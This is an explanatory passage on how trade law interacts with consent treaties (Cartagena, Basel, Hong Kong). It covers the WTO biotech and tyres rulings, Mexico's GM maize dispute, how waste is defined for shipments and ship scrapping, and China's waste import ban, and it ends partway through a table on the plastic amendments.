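The complainants lost most of their arguments about the moratorium. They had argued that it lacked a risk assessment and sufficient evidence, but the panel found no breach of the rules requiring these, because the EU had delayed its decisions without refusing anything. The panel regarded the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a protective measure in itself. A government with doubts about a crop can therefore take the time it needs to examine them without first producing a risk assessment, but it must eventually decide, and it needs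 the assessment if it refuses.

The national bans failed largely because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops before approval and kept to their conclusions after reviewing evidence the national governments submitted later. The panel held that the evidence was not "insufficient" under Article 5.7, since experts had been able to assess the risks.

This reasoning gives little weight to how cautious a government wants to be. The EU argued that a study good enough for a regulator willing to accept a small risk might not be enough for one that wants almost none, but the panel rejected this argument. In 2008, in a later dispute over hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, accepted that new research can make once-adequate evidence insufficient. Renewed concern is therefore not enough for a government to depart from an old assessment, but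 new scientific evidence can be.

The panel did not rule on much of the public argument about modified food. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a trade-law blog's summary of the interim report, lists five matters that the panel said it had not examined: the safety of modified products, whether they are "like" conventional ones, the EU's right to require approval before sale, whether its product-by-product assessment system complied with WTO law, and the conclusions of the EU's scientific committees.

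Nothing in this ruling therefore prevents a country from requiring its consent before the first import of modified seed. But the country could lose a similar case if it never finishes considering the request, or if it bans seed that its own scientists have cleared.

The EU did not appeal. It reported good progress in technical talks with the complainants at a meeting in February 2008, according to the WTO (2008). The American government's case page, USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, still gives the status of the dispute as pending. (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative.)

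### Why the panel did not apply the Cartagena Protocol

The EU had hoped the panel would interpret the SPS Agreement less strictly by reading it together with the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Cartagena Protocol. It relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31(3)(c) requires an interpreter to take into account relevant rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties".

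The argument depended on who "the parties" were. The panel in *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (WTO, 2006) took them to be all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, which meant every WTO member. Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and the United States had not signed it. The panel therefore had no duty to take the Protocol into account. It treated the Convention on Biological Diversity the same way, because the United States had signed but never ratified it.

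The panel based its reading partly on the text. Elsewhere the Vienna Convention uses the phrase "the parties to a dispute", so its drafters could have used similar words here if they had meant a smaller group. The panel also relied on consent. Interpreters must apply Article 31(3)(c), and another treaty can therefore lead them to prefer one reading of a trade rule over another. The panel could not see why a sovereign state would agree to let a treaty it had decided not to accept affect its trade obligations.

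Critics object that hardly any treaty could pass this test. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory but in practice cannot join United Nations treaties. Even the Basel Convention would fail because the United States has not joined it. If Germany complained to the WTO about Nigeria's refusal of a waste shipment, a panel that applied this test would have no duty to consider the Basel Convention, although both countries belong to it.

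*WTO and MEAs* (2007), a post on the same trade-law blog, calls the ruling ambivalent and suggests that the panel did not need to go so far. None of the complainants had joined the Protocol, so the EU would have lost this argument even if "the parties" meant only the countries in the dispute, as the panel also noted. The panel left open whether it could have considered a treaty that bound all the disputing countries if all of them had asked it to. The blogger suspects that the panel was glad to avoid that question.

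The panel's conclusion is hard to fault on the facts of this case. If the EU could have used the Protocol to reduce American trade rights, it would have changed its bargain with the United States by making a separate one with other countries. The wider reading is harder to defend, because two countries that have both joined the Protocol have accepted its terms, and neither could fairly complain if a panel took those terms into account. The wider reading does keep WTO rules uniform. Without it, the same sentence might mean one thing between the EU and Kenya and another between the EU and the United States.

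The panel accepted a more limited use of other treaties. They may help to show the ordinary meaning of a word, much as a dictionary does, even if some of the disputing countries have not joined them. The Appellate Body had used environmental treaties in this way when it decided, in a case about shrimp, that "natural resources" could include living things. The EU listed the provisions it wanted the panel to consider but, according to the panel, did not explain how they helped to interpret the trade rules.

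The EU also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. If the principle had become part of general international law, it would have bound the complainants whichever treaties they had joined. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach" and had no single agreed wording. Like the Appellate Body in 1998, the panel declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. The Appellate Body had found that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, but that governments cannot use the principle on its own to justify breaching other SPS rules.

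Applying the Protocol might have changed little, because it also requires a risk assessment and the national bans were not based on an adequate one. The Protocol would have helped more with a refusal based on real uncertainty. Article 10(6) does not make such a refusal provisional or oblige the importing state to look for better evidence, although an exporter can ask for a review if new evidence appears. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement requires the importing state itself to look for better evidence and review its refusal.

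### Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres

A ban on imported waste, or on goods that will soon become waste, usually raises questions under another WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI forbids most import bans. Article XX(b) excuses a measure that is "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health, provided the government does not apply it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries or disguises a restriction on trade.

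Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer. Manufacturers can retread a car tyre only once, so an imported retread becomes waste sooner than a new tyre. Dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed in rainwater that collects in discarded tyres, and tyre fires give off toxic smoke. Brazil did not contest that its ban was inconsistent with Article XI and defended it on health grounds, according to the Appellate Body's report, *Brazil – Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* (WTO, 2007).

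The EU, which had brought the complaint, argued that Brazil had to show how far the ban had reduced the number of waste tyres, and doubted that Brazil could do this without figures. It also argued that Brazil had reasonable alternatives to a ban, such as better collection and disposal.

The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that the ban could be "necessary". Brazil could show through reasoning, without precise figures, that the ban was likely to make a material contribution to its aim. Better disposal would not have been an equal substitute, because landfilling or burning old tyres creates its own risks. Under this part of the ruling, countries may try to keep foreign waste out and do not have to accept it and build more plants to deal with it.

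Brazil still lost because of its exceptions. It continued to admit retreaded tyres from its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc. Brazil had created this exemption after losing an arbitration that Uruguay brought against the restrictions, according to the Center for Inter-legality Research's case note, *Brazil — Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. Brazilian courts had also allowed companies to import used tyres, which they could retread there.

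The WTO panel found that the imports allowed under court orders made Brazil's ban unjustifiably discriminatory. It accepted the MERCOSUR exemption because the volumes were too small to undermine the ban. USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* reports that the Appellate Body rejected this test. The Appellate Body held that a government must justify discrimination by reasons connected with the purpose of its measure. Mosquitoes can breed in discarded tyres from any country, and Brazil had exempted its neighbours to obey the arbitrators, a reason unrelated to health.

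*The Brazilian Tyres Case* (Lavranos, 2009) criticises the Appellate Body for showing "remarkably little deference" to the MERCOSUR tribunal. The criticism has some force, since obeying that tribunal put Brazil in breach of WTO law. But Brazil had not used its health defence in the MERCOSUR case, and the WTO ruling did not require it to open its market to European tyres. Brazil could instead comply by closing the exceptions to its import ban, which would have protected public health better than the ban as it stood.

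Hazardous waste could raise the same problem. A country might refuse German batteries on health grounds but accept identical ones from a neighbour under a regional trade deal. Basel allows the refusal, but under the tyres ruling the country would have to give a health-related reason for the difference. Poor equipment at a German recycler would not count, because the batteries are going to a plant in the importing country. Other WTO members later questioned China's ban on many kinds of imported waste.

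Rotterdam's rule on domestic production makes this mistake less likely, because it removes the most obvious evidence of protectionism. A state that refuses a listed chemical may still have to show that its ban is necessary. France showed this for its ban on asbestos, including chrysotile, which the parties to Rotterdam have been unable to list. The ban covered domestic production as well as imports, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Canada's challenge to it.

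### Mexico's restrictions on modified maize

Mexico belongs to the Cartagena Protocol, but the United States, its main foreign supplier of maize, does not. In February 2023 a Mexican presidential decree banned modified maize in dough and tortillas and required officials to replace it gradually in animal feed and industrial food production. The government said it was protecting biodiversity, farming communities, food traditions and health. Some of these reasons resemble the considerations Article 26 of the Protocol allows.

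The United States challenged the decree under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a regional trade treaty with its own rules on food safety and plant health. A panel upheld all seven American claims in its final report of 20 December 2024. It found that the restrictions were not based on science (Reuters, *US wins Mexico GM corn dispute case*, 2024) and that they breached the treaty's rules on market access.

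Mexico had gathered studies suggesting possible harm but had not carried out a risk assessment that met the treaty's requirements. Its position was much like that of the European governments in 2006, because its own health regulator had authorised many kinds of modified maize for food before the decree. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that it address them through a proper risk assessment.

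Mexico also relied on a USMCA exception for measures that fulfil legal obligations to indigenous peoples. Kobayashi, in *Mexico — Measures Concerning Genetically Engineered Corn*, a Japanese commentary on the case, explains that the panel rejected this defence because the decree was a disguised restriction on trade, without deciding whether it fulfilled such obligations. The panel also avoided ruling on Mexico's arguments about public morals and the conservation of natural resources. The case therefore leaves open how much weight a trade panel would give to indigenous communities' interest in traditional maize if the importing government had done its scientific work.

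Kobayashi adds that the panel departed from WTO precedent on how a government's chosen level of protection relates to its risk assessment. USMCA panels do not have to follow WTO rulings, and Kobayashi warns that later cases may be harder to predict. An importing state bound by both USMCA and WTO rules may have to prepare for two versions of what looks like the same test.

Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but said the government would respect it, according to Opportimes, a Mexican business publication. The treaty gave Mexico 45 days to comply. Large sums were at stake, since American maize exports to Mexico were worth $5.6 billion in 2024, according to USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. In February 2025 Mexico withdrew the provisions the United States had challenged.

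The following month, Mexico amended its constitution to prohibit the planting of modified maize. The United States had challenged Mexico's limits on using imported grain, but not its restrictions on growing modified maize. Mexico can therefore keep the planting ban for now while importing modified grain, though a farmer may still sow some of that grain.

### When a permitted refusal breaches trade law

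A consent treaty may allow a refusal that a trade agreement forbids, but the two do not necessarily conflict, because a state with a right to refuse does not have to use it. The state can comply with both treaties by refusing only when trade law also permits it, and a trade panel will usually expect this. The Cartagena Protocol supports this view for stricter national measures, which Article 2 allows only if they accord with a party's other international obligations. Article 4 of the Basel Convention sets a similar limit on additional requirements.

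The conflict is more direct when a treaty requires a state to refuse, as Basel does with American waste that no separate agreement covers. If a party refused such waste but accepted the same kind from Germany, the United States could complain of discrimination at the WTO. The importing state could answer that Basel's duties to track waste and take it back bind Germany but not the United States. That reason is connected with health and the environment, unlike Brazil's reason for exempting its neighbours, so the defence would have a fair chance. The tribunals in these three cases did not have to decide whether such a defence succeeds.

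Failing to answer is especially risky for an importing state when the request is to import modified seed. The Cartagena Protocol protects a state that does not answer, but if both countries belong to the WTO, the exporting state can complain of undue delay under the SPS Agreement. A ministry with only two officials would have a better excuse for delay than the EU had, but it would still do well to reply, explain what information it lacks and set a date for its decision.

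A government can defend an outright refusal under trade law more easily if it has assessed the risk itself and treats similar products alike, and less easily if its own scientists have already cleared the product. Basel and Rotterdam do not require reasons, so a ministry that refuses a cargo without recording why has complied with the consent treaty. But it may have to reconstruct its reasons years later for a trade panel, and it may have no good ones if it really acted to protect a local company.

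A government may face no penalty under trade law for an unjustified refusal. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so an exporting company has to persuade its own government to act. A government that loses has to change its measure but normally does not have to compensate exporters for past losses. The EU's moratorium had lasted about four years before the panel was set up, and the ruling took another three. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so some losing governments have been able to stall rulings by appealing.

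These delays are most useful to large importers. The EU could endure years of litigation and risk retaliation against its exports. A small country that depends on American grain or on access to the American market might withdraw a justified refusal as soon as the United States threatened to file a complaint.

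## Waste relabelled as products, and ships sent for scrap

An importing state can refuse waste only if someone asks for its consent, and the exporter has to ask only if the cargo counts as waste. Under Article 2 of the Basel Convention, waste is anything that its holder disposes of, intends to dispose of, or must dispose of under national law. An exporter who can plausibly describe a cargo as a product therefore does not have to ask for consent.

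"Disposal" has a wider meaning in the Basel Convention than in ordinary speech. It includes recycling metals and re-refining used oil, as well as landfill and incineration, according to the Convention Secretariat's *Instruction Manual on the Prosecution of Illegal Traffic of Hazardous Wastes* (2012). A dead car battery is therefore waste even if a recycler pays for it, but a working one that someone will put in another car is not.

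Suppose a trader in country A sends 500 old laptops to a buyer in country C. If the buyer will shred them for their metal, they are waste. If the buyer will resell them as computers, they are second-hand goods and the Convention does not apply. A customs officer who opens the container cannot tell which the buyer will do.

The two governments may also disagree about whether a cargo is waste. C's power to define waste as hazardous in its own law covers only things that are already waste. If A regards broken laptops awaiting repair as goods and C regards them as waste, the Convention does not settle whose view prevails. EU law resolves such disputes by treating the cargo as waste. The Basel parties have so far only invited one another, in 2025, to explain how they handle such disputes, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

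### Recycling as a label

The labels in the early scandals were false. According to Krueger, the Italian company behind the Koko shipment described its waste as substances "relating to the building trade". *From Waste to Resources* (Lucier and Gareau, 2015), a study of the Convention's politics, recounts that the Khian Sea unloaded part of its ash, labelled as fertiliser, onto a Haitian beach at night.

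Exporters increasingly described their waste as bound for recycling or further use, which was harder to disprove. In Greenpeace's records, which Krueger cites, this was the stated purpose of about 30 per cent of waste trade proposals between 1980 and 1988, 54 per cent in 1989–90 and 90 per cent in 1993. These figures count the proposals Greenpeace knew about, not tons shipped, and some of the recycling was no doubt real. Krueger suggests that the Convention itself encouraged the shift towards recycling proposals.

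Labelling a shipment as recycling does not remove the duty to obtain consent. Lucier and Gareau write that the original consent rule left out waste bound for recycling, but Annex IV, the Convention's list of disposal operations, includes recycling. The label still helped exporters, because it fitted one of Article 4's grounds for export and the 1994 decision exempted recycling until the end of 1997. A ministry might also be more willing to accept a cargo that had some value.

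Greenpeace complained of both "sham" and "dirty" recycling. In a sham scheme, the buyer recovers little or nothing and dumps the load. A government that discovers this can treat the shipment as illegal traffic, because the exporter obtained its consent by misrepresentation. In a dirty scheme, the buyer recovers the metal but poisons workers or neighbours. The paperwork may be accurate, so their safety depends on whether either government has checked the plant.

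### The Probo Koala

In 2006 the commodity trader Trafigura used a chartered tanker, the Probo Koala, to wash a cheap, sulphurous petrol ingredient with caustic soda at sea. This left about 500 cubic metres of liquid waste. The ship began to unload it in Amsterdam as ordinary tank washings. After people nearby complained of the smell, the waste company tested the liquid and steeply raised its price for taking it. Trafigura took the waste back on board, and the Dutch authorities let the ship leave.

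In August a newly licensed company in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, accepted the waste for a small fraction of the Amsterdam price and dumped it at sites around the city. Tens of thousands of people sought medical help, and the Ivorian authorities linked at least 15 deaths to the dumping. Trafigura denied that the waste could have caused deaths or serious injuries.

The Basel Convention, in InforMEA's text, excludes waste from "the normal operations of a ship" if another international instrument covers its discharge. The main such instrument is MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which requires ports to provide facilities for ships' waste but has no consent procedure. The exclusion makes sense for a tanker that rinses its tanks between cargoes, because getting written consent from each port's government to unload the dirty water would be impractical.

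Washing petrol with caustic soda is an industrial process, so it is hard to call it a normal operation of a ship. But if Basel applied, it was unclear which country was the state of export, because the waste was produced at sea. The Netherlands became a plausible candidate once the ship had unloaded some of the waste onto a barge in Amsterdam. In 2010 a Dutch court fined Trafigura €1 million for illegally exporting the waste and for concealing its dangers in Amsterdam. On that view, the law already prohibited the shipment, and officials could have stopped it if they had not treated the waste as a matter for the port.

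Since 2014, international safety rules have banned production processes of this kind on ships during a voyage. The ban removes one source of such waste, but officials must still decide what counts as a ship's normal operations.

### Used electronics

A container of old electronics may hold working, repairable and dead machines. The dead machines contain copper and gold worth recovering, along with lead and other poisons. If an exporter declares the whole load as equipment for repair, the importing state may receive hazardous waste it never agreed to take. Some of it may then go to workshops where people burn the plastic off cables to reach the copper.

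Before 2025, much non-hazardous electronic scrap could move without consent, so officials who had established that a load was waste also had to decide whether it was hazardous. In June 2022 the parties agreed to bring all electronic waste under the consent procedure from 1 January 2025, according to the Basel Convention's questions and answers. One new entry, A1181, covers hazardous electronic waste. Another, Y49, covers the rest, including components and the fragments left after shredding, according to the convention's summary.

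The distinction still matters for the ban on exports from rich states to poor ones. Germany must forbid exports of A1181 waste to Ghana, but the Convention would let it send Y49 waste there with Ghana's consent.

The amendments bind every party that did not formally reject them, according to the Basel Convention's *E-waste Amendments*. In June 2026 the EU was still asking for guidance on which rules apply when only one of two trading countries has accepted the amendments. The Recycled Materials Association warned in *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* that American exporters would lose many of their markets because the United States is not a party to the convention.

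The amendments do not determine when a used laptop becomes waste. The parties are still testing guidelines on this question. Under these, used equipment can count as a product if the exporter tests it before shipment and shows that it works, or, under certain conditions, if it is being sent for repair. At a working group meeting in June 2026, the secretariat reported only two comments from governments on the guidelines, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026). Malaysia told the meeting that it had banned all imports of electronic waste. Its officials therefore do not have to assess each request for consent, but they still have to work out which machines are waste.

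### When a ship becomes waste

A ship on its way to be scrapped can often sail under its own power and carry a last cargo. In 2004 the Basel parties recognised that a ship can be waste and still count as a ship under other international rules. But a working ship normally becomes waste only when its owner intends to scrap it, and the owner can keep that intention private until the ship has left port.

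Owners often sell old ships to cash buyers, who pay at once and resell them to yards, mostly in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The original owner can then claim to have sold a working ship. The cash buyer may give the ship a new name and flag for its last voyage, which makes the ownership harder to trace and takes the ship outside the old flag state's rules.

Under the Basel Convention, the state of export is the state where the movement of waste begins, so changing a ship's flag does not change it. But there may be no state of export if the ship is on the high seas when its owner decides to scrap it, because the Convention covers only movements that start in an area under some state's jurisdiction. The government of the last port may not learn of the decision until the ship is on a beach in Bangladesh.

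Nobody disputed who owned the Clemenceau, a retired French aircraft carrier, or where its voyage began. France sent the ship, which had asbestos on board, under tow from Toulon to a breaker's yard in India at the end of 2005. The French government argued that a warship was military equipment, not waste. In February 2006 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suspended the export, and President Jacques Chirac ordered the ship home. A British yard eventually dismantled it. The owner of a ship still carrying cargo can argue much more easily than France could that the ship is not waste.

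In March 2018 the Rotterdam district court convicted the Dutch shipping company Seatrade of illegally exporting four refrigerated cargo ships, which had left Rotterdam and Hamburg in 2012 and ended up with shipbreakers in South Asia and Turkey. The court found that the ships were waste, even though they were still seaworthy and insured, because Seatrade had already decided to scrap them when they left port.

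Under the ruling, an owner cannot avoid the waste rules merely by keeping a ship in working order. Prosecutors still have to prove when the owner decided to scrap the ship, for example from emails or from a sale contract that priced it by its weight in steel. This is much harder if the owner waited until the ship was at sea, or put little in writing.

### Whether the Hong Kong Convention replaces Basel's consent rule

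The Hong Kong Convention deals specifically with ship recycling. Governments adopted it in 2009 under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and it took effect on 26 June 2025. A ship must carry an inventory of its hazardous materials, and only an authorised yard may dismantle it, following a plan written for that ship. The flag state must have the ship surveyed and certified as ready for recycling.

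These duties fall on the flag state and the yard's state, so nobody has to identify a state of export. The yard's state must approve the plan, but it can choose to treat 14 days of silence as approval. The Hong Kong Convention has no equivalent of Basel's ban on exports from rich states to poor ones. It also excludes warships, so it would not have covered the Clemenceau.

An International Maritime Organization committee drafted guidance under which the Basel Convention would not apply to ships recycled under the Hong Kong Convention's procedures, if the states concerned had joined both treaties. In June 2026 Norway and Japan asked the Basel working group to recommend adopting the guidance. Japan argued that the Hong Kong Convention qualified as a separate agreement under Article 11 of Basel, which requires such agreements to be no less environmentally sound than Basel itself. India supported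 the proposal, arguing that applying both treaties would add paperwork with little environmental benefit.

The EU thought it was too early to decide whether Article 11 applied, because governments had little experience with the new treaty. It argued, in statements collected in the Council of the European Union's *Fifteenth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Basel Convention* (2026), that states could apply both treaties together, as its own members already did. The United States worried that a ruling on Article 11 would reopen other agreements made under it.

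Critics argued that the Hong Kong Convention protected people and the environment less well than Basel. They included the UN's special rapporteur on toxics and human rights and, more surprisingly, the International Ship Recycling Association. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a campaign group, pointed to a recent oil spill in India from a ship run onto a beach for dismantling, a method the convention permits.

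BIMCO's *Basel OEWG outcome brings ship recycling clarity closer* (2026), a statement from a shipowners' association, presents the meeting as a success because parties "did not support" applying both treaties to old ships. This seems to conflict with the EU's position. The meeting's decision invited comments until 30 October 2026 and recommended that the next conference examine how the treaties fit together, without lowering the protection under either.

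BIMCO has a better argument about practice. It points out that Basel's drafters had packaged waste in mind, and that many South Asian yards have improved their facilities to meet the Hong Kong rules. A treaty that requires an authorised yard and an inventory of the asbestos on board may well do more for shipbreakers than a consent form that no owner sends. The Hong Kong Convention's weaker approval rule does not by itself disqualify it, since Basel's Article 11 leaves room for looser forms of consent. But replacing Basel would do more than reduce paperwork, because it would end the ban on sending ships from rich countries to poor ones.

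### Industry's case for reuse and repair

Repairing a laptop saves the materials and energy that a new one would need, and gives someone a cheap computer. If the law treats the broken laptop as waste, the exporter has to go through the slow consent procedure. For a machine worth $50, the cost of the procedure can easily exceed the profit from the repair.

An electronics recycler told Lucier and Gareau that developing countries refused shipments of repairable equipment because the ban had led them to regard it as hazardous waste. The Bureau of International Recycling, a trade association for companies that process scrap, said in June 2026 that the new rules on electronic waste had disrupted some shipments, and it welcomed the idea of limits on contamination in each load. The Basel Action Network objected to draft guidance that applied a 10 per cent allowance to entries that contained no such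 figure.

Katharina Kummer Peiry, a former head of the Convention's secretariat, argued in 2013 that concern about electronics exports was out of date because higher material prices and new technology had made the scrap too valuable to dump. This is only partly convincing, because a buyer is unlikely to throw away copper but may well throw away the leaded glass and plastic that remain. Higher copper prices also make it more profitable to burn cables in the open.

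Lucier and Gareau are more suspicious of the talk of "resources". They think it helps companies send more toxic material to poor countries, under rules that the companies help to write. They note that recyclers attended the secretariat's 2011 expert meeting on the subject, but that the organisers invited no environmental groups. Their criticism applies well to dirty recycling, but much less to the sale of a laptop that works or needs only a new screen.

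Industry's strongest complaint is about delay, and governments could address much of it by replying faster, without changing the definition of waste. But faster replies would not help a company whose repairable equipment counts as hazardous waste and falls under the export ban.

### Changing what counts as waste

Because the Convention defines waste through disposal, the parties can change what counts as waste by amending the list of disposal operations in Annex IV. They revised the annex in May 2025 but left out two contested operations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

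One was "preparing for re-use". Supporters pointed out that workers can sort and clean some of the items in a waste shipment so that people can use them again. Opponents feared that exporters would declare this purpose for loads that the buyer would throw away. That risk was real, but leaving the operation out makes it easier for exporters to argue that sorting and cleaning is not disposal, so the load is not waste. Even a misleading notice would give the importing state a chance to refuse.

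The other was open burning. Some countries wanted it on the list so they could prosecute anyone who exported a load for another purpose and then burned it. Others worried that listing it would make the practice look acceptable. The parties agreed to continue work on both operations.

Countries also differ on whether to treat "black mass", the powder left after machines crush old batteries, as waste or as a raw material. In June 2026, delegates were still debating whether retreading a tyre recovers waste or renews a product. Norway reported that exporters were shipping shredded plastic as "products" even when it still met the definition of waste.

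The parties began work on textiles in 2025. Some importing countries report receiving huge quantities of second-hand clothes that are unwearable and end up in landfill, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. At the June 2026 meeting, the African group supported requiring consent for both used textiles and textile waste, but Kenya thought this premature, and Angola warned against restricting a trade that employs many people. Kenyan dealers said the trade employs two million people in Kenya alone, and Ghanaian dealers said that only a small proportion of the imports was waste. Both groups have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, but the governments' caution suggests that the jobs matter.

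Most delegates wanted to begin with guidance on telling used clothes from waste. This order is sensible because the Convention's lists cover only waste, so adding textiles to them would not bring in clothes that will be worn again. The working group invited comments on the options until 30 November 2026, for the next conference. The drafters of the guidance will have to decide how many unwearable items a bale may contain before the whole bale counts as waste.

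## China's waste import ban and the plastic waste amendments, 2017–2026

China, the largest importer of waste, stopped buying much of it while the Basel parties argued over what counted as waste. Chinese factories had used foreign scrap as a raw material since the 1980s. *Circular Economy and the Changing Geography of International Trade in Plastic Waste* describes "plastic villages" that depended almost entirely on recycling, and values China's plastic recycling business at about $15.8 billion by 2017. *China's plastic import ban increases prospects of environmental impact mitigation* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) puts plastic waste imports before the ban at 8.88 million tons a year, with as much as 70.6 per cent buried or mismanaged.

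On 18 July 2017 China notified the WTO that it would ban imports of 24 kinds of solid waste by the end of the year. In the notification (WTO, 2017), China said inspectors had found large amounts of dirty and even hazardous waste mixed into scrap meant for factories. It called the measure urgent and gave other governments two days, until 20 July, to comment.

The list comprised eight kinds of plastic waste from households and other everyday sources, unsorted paper, 11 kinds of textile waste and four kinds of vanadium slag, a residue of metal production (Huatai's *China Implements Stricter Regulation on Solid Waste Importation from 2018*). The ban took effect on 31 December 2017. In April 2018 the government added 32 more kinds of waste, 16 from the end of 2018 and 16 from the end of 2019 (IEA's *Announcement on Adjustment to the Catalogue*). From 1 January 2021 it banned all imports of solid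 waste (Xinhua's *China to ban all imports of solid waste from 2021*, 2020). Imports had already fallen from 42.27 million tons in 2017 to 13.48 million in 2019 (Shine's *Solid waste imports fall ahead of ban*).

A Chinese environment official, Guo Jing, defended the ban by citing Basel's rule that waste may not be exported without the importing state's written consent (China Daily (2017)). The rule only partly fitted the case, because it covered only hazardous waste and waste collected from households. The Convention listed solid plastic waste among the materials presumed harmless, and exporters shipped most sorted plastic scrap without needing anyone's consent. Basel obliges exporting states to respect another party's import ban only for waste that the Convention covers. To keep out the rest, China had to rely on its own customs officers, and it had far more of them than most importing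 states.

### Complaints at the WTO

The United States, the EU, Australia, Canada and South Korea asked about the ban at a WTO committee meeting in October 2017, according to Scoop's *China’s import ban on solid waste queried*. They mainly wanted to know which materials it would cover. The American delegation was worried about scrap metal, and China's delegation promised to pass the questions on. American companies had sold China $5.6 billion of scrap in 2016, according to their trade association, cited in Reuters' *U.S. asks China not to implement ban on foreign garbage* (2018).

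The objections had sharpened by March 2018. *China bites back after diplomats criticize scrap ban* (Staub, 2018) reports that the United States accused China of treating foreign scrap differently from its own, and that the EU said the ban was pushing material into countries without sound environmental practices. A Chinese spokesperson replied that it was hypocritical for the United States to restrict high-technology exports to China but object when China restricted imports of "foreign garbage".

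A year later the United States set out its case in more detail in a statement circulated as the WTO's *China* (2019). It complained that China had refused to arrange meetings with its environmental experts and had put rules into force well before the customary six months had passed. It also argued that scrap sorted for recycling, with a price on a world market, is not waste. China had set import standards for 21 categories of non-ferrous metal scrap, but its domestic standards covered only three metals and were all voluntary.

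The complaint about unequal standards was the strongest of these, because trade law restricts how far governments can treat similar products differently. The argument from price is weaker, because a buyer can pay for a bale while wanting only two thirds of it and dumping the rest cheaply. On the definition problem, China replied, as quoted by REB News, that processed material that met national product standards was no longer waste and could enter as ordinary goods. Exporters could therefore still sell plastic pellets to China, but the washing and sorting, and the rubbish they produced, would stay abroad.

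All this took place in committees, which can question a measure but cannot strike it down. China kept the ban and widened it.

### Where the plastic went

The best-known estimate of the ban's effect is a 2018 projection by Brooks, Wang and Jambeck, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Scientists calculate impact of China's ban on plastic waste imports*. They calculated that the ban would displace about 111 million tonnes of plastic waste by 2030. China had taken about 106 million tonnes since 1992, nearly half of all recorded imports, and China and Hong Kong together had taken more than 72 per cent.

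"Displaced" here means plastic that China would otherwise have imported. It might go to another country, or to a landfill, incinerator or recycler in the exporting country. The projection does not separate these outcomes. Because the total depends on how strictly China applied the ban, the researchers also modelled bans that stopped only 75 or 50 per cent of imports (Our World in Data's *Cumulative displaced plastic waste as a result of Chinese import ban*).

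Some of the plastic went to other importers. Imports rose sharply in Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Turkey soon after the announcement. Wen and colleagues used United Nations trade records to compare plastic waste imports in 2018 with those before the ban. China's imports fell to 4.6 per cent of their earlier level, while those of five Southeast Asian countries rose to 3.62 times their earlier level. Malaysia became the largest importer in the sample.

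World trade in plastic waste fell by 45.5 per cent over the same period, from 14.3 million to 7.8 million tons. This probably overstates the change, because before the ban about 3.2 million tons a year went through Hong Kong on the way to mainland China and was counted twice, on arrival in Hong Kong and again when it left. Counting it once would bring the fall closer to a third.

By the figures in Wen and colleagues, American exports of plastic waste fell by 54.1 per cent, but the share going to the five Southeast Asian countries rose from 5.24 to 46.5 per cent. Those countries were therefore receiving about four times as much American plastic waste as before. *China’s Import Ban of Recyclable Plastic Materials Generated Trade Surplus*, from the Plastics Industry Association, an American trade group, wrongly takes a 38.1 per cent drop in American exports of plastic scrap as a sign that the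 material was not diverted to other countries.

Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and India also announced temporary import restrictions. In 2019, exports to the five Southeast Asian countries from states that had reported their figures fell by 32 per cent to 1.33 million tons, still well above the level before China's ban.

Thakur's *Global Impact of a Unilateral Waste Trade Regulation* estimates the ban's effect by comparing trade from 2014 to 2020 in the kinds of waste it affected, such as plastic, paper and metal, with trade in rubber and leather waste, which it did not cover. If the two groups would otherwise have moved together, the gap that opened between them after 2016 implies that the ban reduced trade in the affected kinds by 19.8 to 21.5 per cent.

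Thakur estimates that the ban cut low-income countries' imports by 24 to 29 per cent in 2017 but had raised them by 39 to 56 per cent by 2020. Thakur concludes that these countries still made a net saving of $83 million to $375 million in environmental costs over the whole period, because the early reductions outweighed the later rise.

I would not put much weight on that saving.

The ban took effect only on the last day of 2017, so it is hard to see why it would have cut other countries' imports by a quarter that year, although Chinese customs had already become stricter. The calculation also values the damage at $4 to $18 a ton wherever the waste ends up, even though a ton burned beside a village does more harm than a ton in a lined pit. The later rise is easier to reconcile with the trade records for plastic, which show the diversion starting sooner.

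The environmental effects were also mixed. Wen and colleagues estimated the effects of treating each ton in its new location and valued them at a net saving of about €2.35 billion a year. Freshwater pollution and exposure to carcinogens fell, but the contribution to global warming rose because rich countries burn more of their plastic, while China had buried more of it. For lack of data, the study treated dumped plastic as properly landfilled, so its estimates are of little use for judging the worst sites in China or Malaysia.

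China paid a price too. *The waste ban in China* cites research that found a shortage of recycled plastic there after the ban.

### Norway's proposal

The Basel Convention gave little help to the countries that received the diverted plastic, because most of the plastic could be shipped without their consent. Norway proposed amendments in 2018 to change this, and the parties adopted them at their conference of 29 April to 10 May 2019. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2021, the same day as China's total ban.

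The amendments sort plastic waste into three entries, set out in the Basel Convention decision.

| Entry | What it covers | Consent needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3210 | Hazardous plastic waste | Yes | Cable covering with enough lead in it to be toxic |
| Y48 | All plastic waste outside the other two entries | Yes | A bale of unsorted household packaging |
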